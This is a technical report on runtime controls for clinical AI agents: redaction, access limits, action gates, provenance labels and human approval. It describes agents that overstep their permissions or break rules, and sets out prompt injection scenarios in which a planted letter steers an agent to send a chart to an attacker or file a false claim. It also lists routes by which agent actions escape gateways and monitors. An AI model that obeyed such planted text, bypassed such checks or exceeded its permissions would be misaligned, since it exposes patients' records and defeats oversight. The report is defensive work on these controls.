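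*Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes hiding much more. It treats diagnoses, medications and lab results as sensitive too, and encrypts them before the text leaves the user's device. The model provider would then receive very little readable patient information, but an agent needs to read a patient's diagnosis to compare it with an insurer's criteria.

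Stand-in tokens protect only the values the filter finds. Xia and Park say their system is not guaranteed to find every sensitive value, and any it misses goes to the provider unchanged. The table of real values also becomes a target for attackers. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a similar design for agents, restores values only at an authorized tool or a final processing step. Its remaining risks include an attacker using a stolen credential to restore them.

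In Version A, a filter that replaces every email address with a token would also replace the attacker's, which becomes `EMAIL_2`. If the model follows the letter and proposes sending the chart to `EMAIL_2`, trusted code then restores the attacker's address and delivers the chart. SlotGuard checks that a token exists, has the right type and stays within the allowed scope, and it rejected all 64 of the invalid requests that Xia and Park constructed. The attacker's address could still pass the checks on existence and type, because the software itself created the token when it read the letter. The clinic's gate therefore has to check the real address before the message goes out, since `EMAIL_2` doesn't show whose address it is.

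### Where DLP helps

DLP does limit what the model's provider receives. Xia and Park design for a provider that runs the model correctly but may keep the prompts, tool results and logs. They cite a 2023 ChatGPT fault that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. A provider that never received a patient's name can't expose it through such a fault. This benefit doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, and none of the three runtime controls replaces it.

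The same detectors can also inspect what the agent sends out. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) mentions Presidio as a tool that can find and remove sensitive content in the data passing between an agent and its tools. In version A, a detector that opened the attachment would find a patient's name and record number being sent to an unknown address. Finding PHI isn't enough to justify blocking a message, because the clinic's legitimate claims and messages contain PHI too. But the action gate can combine the detector's result with other facts, such as whether the address is on file.

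A check on outgoing traffic covers only the traffic that passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect. A gateway in front of the tools can read the full contents of each call it handles, but a script started by the agent may open its own internet connection and avoid the gateway. The clinic's agent has few routes around the gateway because it has only three fixed tools. If it could run arbitrary code, it would have many more, and the clinic would have to block direct connections before relying on the gateway's checks.

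### Limiting access before retrieval

A filter usually works on data that the agent's software has already fetched. Tallam argues in a June 2026 paper that access should be limited before the fetch. Connections to record systems tend to have broad permissions, so an agent that needs one patient's heart history can often open the whole chart, and other patients' charts too. In Tallam's design, a policy engine decides before each retrieval which records the task justifies opening. The agent can then search only those records, however broadly it words its query.

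The argument for filtering patient data before the model reads it is that nobody can reliably remove its influence afterward. Once a record is in the conversation, it can influence every later step, including a summary or a claim that never quotes it. A filter on the final answer can remove a name or a sentence, but it can't identify every conclusion the model drew from them. Tallam adds that later filtering is not enough in healthcare because HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule can restrict what the agent may see.

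This argument is strongest against filters on the agent's output. It is weaker against input-side DLP, which cleans the text before the model reads it, but input-side DLP removes only identifiers. If the agent opens a full chart to summarize a heart condition, the filter removes the patient's name and leaves the psychiatric notes. If the agent opens the wrong patient's chart, masking could make the error harder to notice, because replacing both names with `PERSON` hides the clearest sign that the chart belongs to somebody else.

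Limiting access by patient is simple. When the staff member starts the referral task, the clinic's software can lock the task to that patient's record number and refuse any `read_chart` call for a different one. A planted letter could then expose at most one chart during that task. It could still expose that chart, which the agent has a legitimate reason to read, so the clinic also needs to check outgoing messages.

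Choosing what the agent may read within a single chart is much harder. A summary of a patient's heart condition may depend on kidney results, or on a psychiatric drug that affects the heart's rhythm. A rule that admits only cardiology notes would hide both. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested made some retrieval errors even with the whole chart open, and too strict a limit could cause more.

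Tallam's evidence doesn't show how tight the limit should be. Tallam supports the design mainly by reasoning about its structure, and the tests cover the core of the policy engine, which made decisions in a few microseconds. A full trial with a working agent is still to come, so nobody yet knows how often these limits would keep an agent from a record it needed. Outside the policy engine, classifying individual records can be slow, and Tallam names this as the main remaining concern about delay.

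## How does an action gate decide whether a tool call may run?

An action gate checks each proposed tool call against a set of rules, then allows the call, changes it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. A rule may concern the call itself, what has already happened in the session, or where the values in the call came from.

### How the gate intercepts a call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate that a developer can add to an existing agent with two lines of code. Those lines modify the library the agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gate server, and waits for a decision.

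Over 1,000 calls on a local deployment, the gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Nobody would notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. A gate in a distant data centre would add network time.

The gate's code and rules must be kept where the model can't change them. If the gate runs on a separate server, the model can influence it only through the calls it proposes. That separation is lost if the agent has a tool that can edit the server's files, or if the rules are only sentences in the prompt. The agent that ordered 34 tests for one patient had its limit in the prompt. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, describes a design for clinical agents in which the planning component can narrow the agent's access but never widen it.

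The safest default is to refuse any tool that the rules don't name. If a supplier's update gives the clinic's agent a fourth tool, `export_records`, the gate blocks it until somebody decides who may use it and for what.

AEGIS works more like a virus scanner. It searches a call's arguments for 22 patterns, such as database attacks, personal data and paths to password files, and allows calls that look low or medium risk. It blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues collected and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. But these patterns aren't specific to a clinic's work. The personal-data pattern might flag the chart in version A, but it would also flag the same chart on its way to the right patient. An organization can add its own rules, and a clinic would depend mostly on those.

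Amending a call is useful when only part of it is wrong. For example, the gate can remove an attachment that the recipient doesn't need and check the call again. The software should tell the model what it removed, or the agent may write in the chart that it sent the whole file. Holding a call means pausing the agent until a person decides.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

When the gate blocks a call, the software still has to return a tool result to the model, because the loop expects one. Including the reason for the block lets the agent try something better, whereas it may repeat the same call if it receives only an error. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, returned a message explaining why a call had failed and which requirement it broke. Based on the transcripts, they think this helped agents find a permitted way to finish the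 task.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) tested a similar arrangement on 580 business scenarios, in areas such as customer service and email. If a call failed a check, the agent received specific feedback, such as the name of a missing field, and had two chances to correct itself. If both attempts failed, the software permanently blocked the call and alerted a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks corrected 30 of the 151 runs that had originally failed and caused 2 of the 429 that had succeeded to fail.

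The test has some weaknesses as evidence for clinical use. None of the scenarios was medical, and most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Naik and colleagues call their checks rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried them out, so they were learned judges. The same model also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so a problem it tends to overlook could affect all three.

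One of these checks looked for tools the agent should have used but skipped. This is close to the most common action failure in PhysicianBench, where the agent described an order in its note but never placed it. However, the check runs only when the agent proposes another call, so it misses an agent that writes its note and stops.

Explaining a refusal can also leak information. Toyoda and colleagues mention a published attack that extracts secrets from refusals. Suppose an agent may propose drug orders but may not read the full medication list. If the gate replies "blocked, the patient takes warfarin", the agent learns something it had no permission to read. Replying "blocked, ask the pharmacist" leaks less but is also less helpful. Limiting retries also helps, because an agent following a planted instruction could use each refusal to adjust its next attempt.

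### When the gate is down

If the gate server crashes, the agent's software can either run calls unchecked (failing open) or refuse them all (failing closed). The clinic should make `file_claim`, `send_message` and `read_chart` fail closed. Staff can file a refused claim by hand an hour later, but an unchecked message could send a chart to a stranger, and nobody could recall it. An unchecked read could open the wrong patient's record. This recommendation is an engineering judgment and assumes that staff can still do the work without the agent. A hospital that let an agent place urgent drug orders would need another way to place them before it could safely fail closed.

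An agent may also crash partway through a task, for example after filing a claim but before telling the patient. The software needs a record of which calls ran so that the restarted agent doesn't file the claim twice.

A gate can also fail unnoticed, because its server may be running when its rules have failed to load, which lets every call pass. Toyoda and colleagues' software checks for this before each experimental run by attempting an action that the rules must refuse. It continues only if the gate refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log. A clinic could do the same check each morning by attempting to send a message to a made-up address.

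Even a working gate sometimes can't fully inspect a call. AEGIS treats a call as suspicious if its arguments are too long or too deeply nested to read in full, which prevents an attacker from hiding malicious content in the part the gate doesn't read.

### Rules about the call itself

Most useful rules compare a call's arguments with facts the organization already holds. For example, they can check whether the patient is the one the task is about, whether the recipient is on file, and whether the amount is within the clinic's normal charge for the visit. A programmer can write each check in a line or two, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive a letter the agent has read is.

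The gate needs the relevant facts, and many tools don't supply them. Hong and colleagues describe an airline tool that cancels a ticket given only its number. They added an argument for the customer's identity so that the gate could check that the customer owns the ticket, and they made similar additions to six of the eight tools in their medical test. The model fills in these arguments and can get them wrong. Where possible, the clinic's software should supply the patient's identity from the staff member's original request.

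The same method can also catch some clinical errors, such as a prescription that conflicts with the patient's allergy list. Zheng and colleagues describe more complicated cases. Cetuximab, a cancer drug, is contraindicated in metastatic colorectal cancer with an activating KRAS mutation, so the gate would check the proposed drug against the genetic report. For a drug cleared by the kidneys, the gate would look up the latest kidney function result and refuse a standard dose if it was below a threshold.

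Zheng and colleagues distinguish these hard contraindications from softer norms, which a doctor may have good reason to depart from. A gate should block an action that violates a hard contraindication. If the action violates a softer norm, the gate should warn, or ask a clinician, who can override the rule by signing and giving a reason. The group includes several hospital doctors, who would have to work under these rules, but it has not built the system. Somebody would also have to keep the rules up to date, because some American cancer guidelines change several times a year, and an old rule could block the drug that the new guideline recommends.

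### Rules about what has already happened

Whether some calls are acceptable depends on what happened earlier in the session. For example, sending a patient's record to a researcher is fine only if the patient agreed, but the call can be identical either way, so the gate has to keep a history of the session.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor called C-Trace that does this for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It turns a session into a list of events, such as user messages, tool calls, consents and requests for erasure. It labels each event with its purpose and with the categories of data it carries, such as a birth date or health information. A component called an extractor finds the categories in the text. C-Trace then checks four predicates, which are conditions that every event must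 satisfy:

- **Consent.** An event may use personal data for a purpose only if the person has already consented to that purpose, unless the policy exempts it.
- **Purpose limitation.** Every purpose must be one that the organization declared in advance.
- **Data minimisation.** A tool call may carry only the categories of data that its purpose requires.
- **Erasure.** After a person asks for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

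Written as a formula, with *e₁, e₂, …* for the events in order and *s* for the person, the erasure rule is:

> For all *i* and *j*: if *eᵢ* = Erasure(*s*) and *j* > *i*, then not discloses(*eⱼ*, *s*).

An American clinic could use the same kind of rule when a patient withdraws permission to share records with a relative. The gate would then block every message to that relative.

C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own consent form or register. If a user tells the agent that the patient agreed yesterday, a model might well accept that claim, but the monitor treats it as text and the consent rule is still not met.

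Kahani and colleagues tested four agents, one of them a medical agent modelled on MedAgentBench, a Stanford benchmark set in a simulated record system. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and were told not to refuse anything, so that any protection had to come from the monitor. The table shows the medical results, with 100 attack conversations for each rule. The last column covers only the attacks that produced a real violation, and shows how many of these C-Trace let through when the extractor randomly missed 10% of data categories.

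| Rule under attack | Attacks that succeeded with no monitor | Attacks that succeeded with Presidio | Violations that C-Trace let through at 10% extractor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50% | 46% | 10% |
| Purpose limitation | 73% | 69% | 0% |
| Data minimisation | 85% | 46% | 2% |
| Erasure | 40% | 40% | 12% |

Presidio, the filter from the previous section, reduced over-collection of data but did little about the other three. It can recognize a birth date in a message, but it doesn't record whether the patient agreed to the use of that date.

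With a perfect extractor, C-Trace let no attacks through and blocked no legitimate conversations in any of the four settings. Kahani and colleagues say this checks the logic of the rules and does not guarantee the same performance in real use. The success test and the monitor use the same list of events and the same policy, so a correctly programmed monitor should score zero. The results with a faulty extractor are more useful to a buyer. When the extractor missed 10% of categories, at most 12% of violations got through, and the medical agent had that highest rate. When the extractor wrongly added categories at the same rate, the monitor blocked 2% of legitimate conversations for the medical agent and at most 16% across the four agents, with the highest rate for a shopping agent.

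Performance fell quickly as the extractor got worse. When it missed a quarter of the categories, 28% of the medical agent's consent violations got through. Recall varied widely among the clinical filters in the previous section, so a clinic's results could fall anywhere in this range. Kahani and colleagues recommend using a high-recall extractor and blocking the call when the data's category is unclear. The purpose rule held up throughout because the policy assigns each tool a purpose in advance, so the rule doesn't need the extractor. A clinic can do the same by giving the agent a separate tool for each purpose, which leaves the gate less text to interpret.

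The monitor itself took about two millionths of a second per event. Kahani and colleagues also wrote its rules in the policy language Rego, so an outside auditor can run them on saved logs. The Rego version and the monitor agreed on all 720 test sessions.

The history of calls also matters because, as Zheng and colleagues warn, an agent may make a series of permitted calls whose combined result the hospital's access policy forbids. For example, an agent might read a research table with no names in it, then an appointment list with names and dates, and work out who the research patients are. A rule that checks each call separately would allow both. Zheng and colleagues propose working out the combined access of the whole plan before it starts, and rejecting the plan if that access breaks the policy. This requires a plan written in advance, but the clinic's agent chooses each step only after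 reading the last result.

### Rules about where the arguments came from

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and whether the clinic trusts that source. With these labels, a gate could allow a message to an address that the staff member typed but hold a message to an address that came from a letter.

The ordinary loop makes this difficult because a proposed call doesn't show whether the request or the letter suggested the address. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading the letter as untrusted, but the clinic's agent reads the letter almost at once, so the gate would hold nearly every call in every referral.

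*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which avoids this by dividing the work between two models. The first receives only the trusted request and writes a short program of tool calls. The second, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts values such as a diagnosis. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, keeps a label on every value and checks the labels before each call.

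For the referral, the program might read the chart, get the diagnosis from the letter, and file the claim. The letter in version A can't add a step that sends the chart elsewhere, because the model that writes the steps never reads the letter.

CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The gap might be wider in a clinic, because CaMeL suits work whose steps are clear from the request. If a letter asks for two blood tests and an appointment, the right steps depend on the letter, which the planning model has no access to.

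FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, keeps a single planning model and hides outside text from it where possible. The planner receives a reference to the letter and can pass it to a tool without reading the letter. When it needs a fact from the letter, it can ask a separate model a narrow question, and the answer must fit a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES labels each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it. A rule can then block an important action that untrusted text has influenced, or a message to someone who isn't allowed to read its contents. The difficulty with the two blood tests remains, because if the planner has to read the letter in full, its later calls become untrusted.

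Neither design determines whether the letter is true. In version B, the program has the right steps and the diagnosis is in the right field. The label helps only because it records that the diagnosis came from outside, so a rule can act on that information.

For coded data, the gate can use a simpler method that doesn't require tracking data through the model. When the agent proposes a claim with a diagnosis code, the gate can look up the code in the chart to check who entered it and whether it appears only in outside documents. This works less well for free text, because the agent may have reworded it.

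### A policy for the clinic

The clinic's three tools need only a short policy. In the pseudocode below, `task.patient` is the patient whose referral the staff member opened, and `registration` is the clinic's own list of insurers and contacts. The gate applies the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that gives an outcome. The exception is an amendment, after which the gate continues down the rules with the changed call.

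```
any tool not named below:
    BLOCK "This tool is not available."

read_chart(patient):
    if patient is not task.patient:
        BLOCK "Only the chart for this task is open."
    ALLOW

file_claim(patient, insurer, visit, diagnosis, amount):
    if patient is not task.patient:
        BLOCK "Wrong patient."
    if insurer is not registration.insurer(patient):
        BLOCK "Insurer does not match registration."
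    if amount is above the clinic's charge for this visit:
        BLOCK "Amount too high."
    if history shows a claim already filed for this visit:
        BLOCK "Already filed."
    if diagnosis appears only in outside documents:
        HOLD for billing staff, and show them the document
    ALLOW

send_message(recipient, text, attachments):
    if recipient is not in registration.contacts(task.patient):
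        BLOCK "Recipient is not on file. Ask staff."
    if history shows permission withdrawn for recipient:
        BLOCK "Ask staff."
    if attachments include anything outside task.documents:
        AMEND by removing it, and tell the model
    ALLOW
```

In version A, the agent first calls `read_chart` for the right patient, and the gate allows it. The model reads the planted instruction and proposes a `send_message` call to the new address with the chart attached. The policy lists the tool, so the gate checks the recipient next. The address isn't among the patient's contacts, so the gate blocks the call. The model receives the short explanation and can go on to file the claim. The clinic's log contains the attempt to send a chart to a stranger, which should prompt somebody to look at the letter.

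The result depends on who can change the contact list. If the portal that accepts letters also lets the sender add a contact, the attacker can register the new address first, and the rule will pass it. The clinic should therefore let only staff or the verified patient change the list. Even then, the attacker might name an address that is on file but wrong for this purpose, such as a former spouse's. The amendment rule limits what that person would receive, and a provenance label on the recipient would show that the address came from the letter.

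The policy also blocks some legitimate work. When a new practice refers a patient for the first time, its address isn't on file, so the agent can't reply until someone adds it.

In version B, the claim passes the checks on patient, insurer, amount and history, but the gate holds it because the diagnosis appears only in the referral letter. Many honest referrals look the same, since the clinic often learns of a diagnosis from the referring doctor. The rule identifies claims that rest on outside evidence, and a person then has to find any false ones.

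### Written rules and learned judges

The clinic's policy consists of symbolic rules, which always give the same answer for the same facts. A gate can instead use a learned judge, which is a trained classifier or second language model that estimates whether a call is safe. Rules are more predictable, but someone has to be able to write them down.

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety to see how often that is possible. In 61% of them, the agent received no explicit rules. In another 24%, it received only general goals, such as declining to give out private information, with no definition of "private". Only seven benchmarks had requirements precise enough to check against a record of the agent's actions.

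They then examined the requirements of three benchmarks in detail: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. About 95% of those needed only simple measures, such as comparing an argument with a database entry or asking the user to confirm in a fixed form. The other five, all medical, needed a history of the session or tracking of where data had gone.

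Medicine was also the hardest of the three domains overall. Code could enforce 42 of 51 airline requirements and 17 of 18 car requirements, but only 34 of 57 (60%) for MedAgentBench. The MedAgentBench figure is also the least certain, because the benchmark came with no safety policy. Hong and colleagues had language models write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis, and no clinician reviewed it. A real hospital's rules might be easier or harder to turn into code.

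Hong and colleagues put 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules into their gate. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dose units for each drug. A hospital pharmacist could supply that knowledge, but the test leaves out some of the rules that would matter most to patients.

GPT-5 was tested on the benchmark's 300 tasks and on 50 hostile ones, in which a simulated user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule. The tests used three setups. In the first, the agent wrote its own web requests to the record system. In the second, it had eight named tools. In the third, it had the same tools, but a gate checked every call. The agent had the full policy in its prompt in all three setups.

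| Arrangement | Ordinary tasks with a violation | Ordinary tasks completed correctly | Hostile tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form web requests | 39% | 64% | 78% |
| Eight named tools | 23% | 59% | 62% |
| Eight named tools and a gate | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The zero violation counts are true by definition, because the same rules blocked calls and defined violations. The more useful finding is that the gate didn't reduce task completion. Completion rose from 59% to 67% when the gate was added to the named tools, a statistically significant difference. Completion with free-form requests was 64%, and the difference between that and 67% could be due to chance.

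Putting rules in a prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them. Without a gate, GPT-5 broke at least one rule in nearly a quarter of the tasks, even though its prompt included every rule and nobody was attacking it. Not all of these violations would have hurt a patient, because Hong and colleagues also counted cases where the agent couldn't supply the information needed to check a rule. Current models may break fewer rules, since GPT-5 has had several successors and violations on the airline tasks fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. A hospital would still have to decide what violation rate it could accept for actions such as drug orders.

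Code couldn't enforce four kinds of requirements across the three benchmarks. Some concerned tone, such as a medical assistant staying neutral and not offering medical judgment. Others required the agent not to make things up, to follow steps in a certain order, or to use common sense about what a user meant. An organization can sometimes replace such a requirement with a narrower one. The clinic can't write a reliable rule against medical advice in messages, but it can restrict the agent to approved templates with blanks for the date and the doctor's name. The agent then couldn't answer unusual questions.

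Hong and colleagues recommend learned judges for requirements that code can't express. A second model can estimate whether a draft message contains medical advice, or flag a diagnosis that nothing else in the chart supports, which is the check version B needs. A judge adds another model call, so it takes seconds where a rule takes milliseconds. It can also be wrong in unpredictable ways, and if it reads the planted text, that text may mislead it too. Hong and colleagues didn't run a judge on the same tasks, so their results don't show how much worse one would have done.

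The two methods can overlap. In AEGIS, an administrator can describe a policy in ordinary language and have a model translate it into a rule. The rule then runs as predictably as any other code, but unless a person has checked the translation, it may enforce the wrong policy.

Symbolic rules have also rarely been tested against determined attackers. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test that adapted its attacks to a policy-based gate. It used a single attack template, and the gate withstood the attacks. An attacker who knows the clinic's rules will look for harmful calls that satisfy them, such as version B.

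### Actions that never reach the gate

All of this assumes that the agent's actions pass through the gate. In *guardscope*, Toyoda and colleagues compared their 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect with eight arrangements of controls, ranging from no control at all to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. By their analysis, five routes escape every arrangement that stops short of the kernel:

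- A tool's own code opens a file or a network connection directly.
- The agent's code contacts another program on the same machine, which then acts for it.
- The agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the agent's software, reversing the usual direction.

For example, if the clinic had a nightly message queue and the agent could write directly to it, a message would go out at midnight without appearing as a `send_message` call.

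Toyoda and colleagues also ran real controls against a fixed set of 15 test actions and used a kernel sensor to see what actually happened. One arrangement combined the agent software's own permission checks with a gateway in front of its tools. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. These tests covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of the analysis is still based on how the controls are designed.

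A control in the kernel can monitor nearly every route, but with much less information. It can detect that a program opened a file or connected to an address, but not which tool call was responsible or which patient the file concerns. The kernel control in the tests also missed all seven tool calls, because it hadn't been set up to monitor the relevant events. The tests measured whether a control checks an action, not whether it then makes the right decision.

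Blocking a route is often easier than monitoring it. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked direct connections to the outside network, both test actions that tried to use one failed. The clinic can do the same, and it can also keep the passwords for the EHR and the messaging system in a separate service behind the gate. A script that bypassed the gate would then have no login to open a chart.

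## When should a person approve the action, and does approval catch errors?

In version B, the clinic's policy relies on a billing clerk to notice that the diagnosis in the held claim is false. Studies of clinicians and of people who supervise other kinds of agent suggest that reviewers miss many errors, and miss more as requests accumulate.

### Holding a call

A hold protects nobody unless the call that runs is the one the person read. In the clinic it would work like this:

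1. The agent proposes a `file_claim` call. The gate saves the exact arguments as a numbered version and pauses the agent.
2. The software shows that version to a named member of the billing staff, along with the letter that supplied the diagnosis.
3. The clerk approves or refuses it, and the log records who decided, when, and on which version.
4. After an approval, the gate runs the saved version. The model doesn't write the call out again.
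5. If the agent proposes anything different, even a changed amount, the gate treats it as a new call and the earlier approval doesn't count.

The gate should also repeat its ordinary checks just before the call runs, because the patient may have changed insurers while the claim waited for approval. If nobody approves or rejects the call by a deadline, the gate should refuse it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that follows the same principle. They cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one a person approved. Their screen takes its facts from a recorder outside the model, never from the agent's description of its own work. The clinic has good reason to copy this, because an agent that treated the letter as true would write a misleading summary of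 the claim without any attempt to deceive.

### Which actions need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Rules block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. The table applies this approach to the clinic and includes ordering, which the clinic's agent can't do but some hospital agents can.

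| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a chart | No, once the text has reached the model | Exposure of a patient's record | A rule that opens only the task's patient |
| Drafting a message or note | Yes, until someone sends or signs it | Little while it remains a draft | Nobody at this stage |
| Sending a message | No | A stranger gets the record, or the patient follows bad advice | A rule for fixed templates to contacts on file, and a clinician for any medical advice |
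| Filing a claim | Partly, because the clinic can correct it later | A false bill and a false diagnosis in the insurer's files | A rule for routine claims, and billing staff when the diagnosis rests on an outside document |
| Ordering a drug or test | Only until someone acts on the order | Direct injury to the patient | A clinician every time, after rules have checked allergies and doses |

Reading a chart doesn't need a person's approval, even though the clinic can't undo it. A clerk who approved each `read_chart` call would only compare two record numbers, and code does that more reliably.

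Letting the agent draft freely is safe only if somebody properly reads each draft before it is sent. The clinic's policy checks the recipient and attachments of each message but not the text, so a message with wrong advice to the right patient would go out. Under the rules in the table, medical advice goes to a clinician first, which closes this gap.

Coding agents can have looser rules than healthcare agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode, the company's coding agent can edit files inside a project without a check because programmers can restore an earlier version. Hospitals can also correct a chart, but a nurse may already have given a drug based on the wrong entry.

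### Do clinicians notice errors in AI drafts?

Biro and colleagues ran the closest test of whether approval catches errors, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, and each of the four was missed by at least 13 physicians. Only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 75% of the group agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

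A second summary, Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits. Since they missed about two thirds of the errors, in roughly a quarter of cases they must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit in a clinic's log therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the facts.

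Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and no real patient was waiting for the replies. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and reviewers who see errors less often may well be less alert.

Live pilots give more reassuring results, but they tested draft replies, which are easier to refuse than an agent's actions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Clinicians in the pilots used between 12% and 36% of the drafts they were offered, and in one pilot they used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits, so they clearly weren't sending every draft as written. A clinician who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write a reply, which takes about as long as it always did, whereas a person who refuses an agent's held action has to do a job they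 expected the agent to finish.

Checking drafts carefully also uses up the time they were meant to save. In one trial in the review, doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Editing the drafts may take physicians longer than writing their own replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations.

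Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, as a good agent's first weeks of use would. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

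The best evidence for human review comes from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because clinicians often remember what was said and can check the note against that memory. The billing clerk in version B has never met the patient, so has no such memory.

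According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. This weakens approval as a safety measure, since Liu and colleagues found that the strongest agents' clinical mistakes were typically omissions.

### How often people approve

Developers of coding agents have much more data on approvals than hospitals do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, which suggests that people review one substantial proposal more carefully than a stream of small ones.

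To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many.

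Anthropic's automatic check, a learned judge, blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison may favor the check because Anthropic was making the case for it and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

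Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A clinic should expect its staff to ask for an "always allow" button, and should decide centrally which actions may have one.

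Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people approve actions they should reject. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who weren't software professionals to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action separately let 40.3% of the overreaching actions through, even though 18 prompts are too few to be very tiring.

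Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet about 60% of the unrequested actions went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of what they were asked about. The groups' screens differed in several ways, so the rules may not be the only cause. Still, reducing the number of prompts seems to do little good if the difficult decisions all come back as prompts.

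### What 400 holds a day would cost

If a larger clinic's gate holds 400 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 3 hours 20 minutes of uninterrupted work every day.

Thirty seconds per item is realistic for routine work. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites a typical load for primary care physicians of 150 inbox messages in 1.5 hours, or 36 seconds each. But thirty seconds is too short to open a referral letter, compare it with the chart and call the practice that sent it, and a clerk who did all this properly for every claim would soon fall behind.

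If rules settled 90% of these actions, the reviewer could spend three minutes on each of the remaining 40 and finish in two hours.

### Better holds

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

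Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
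| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

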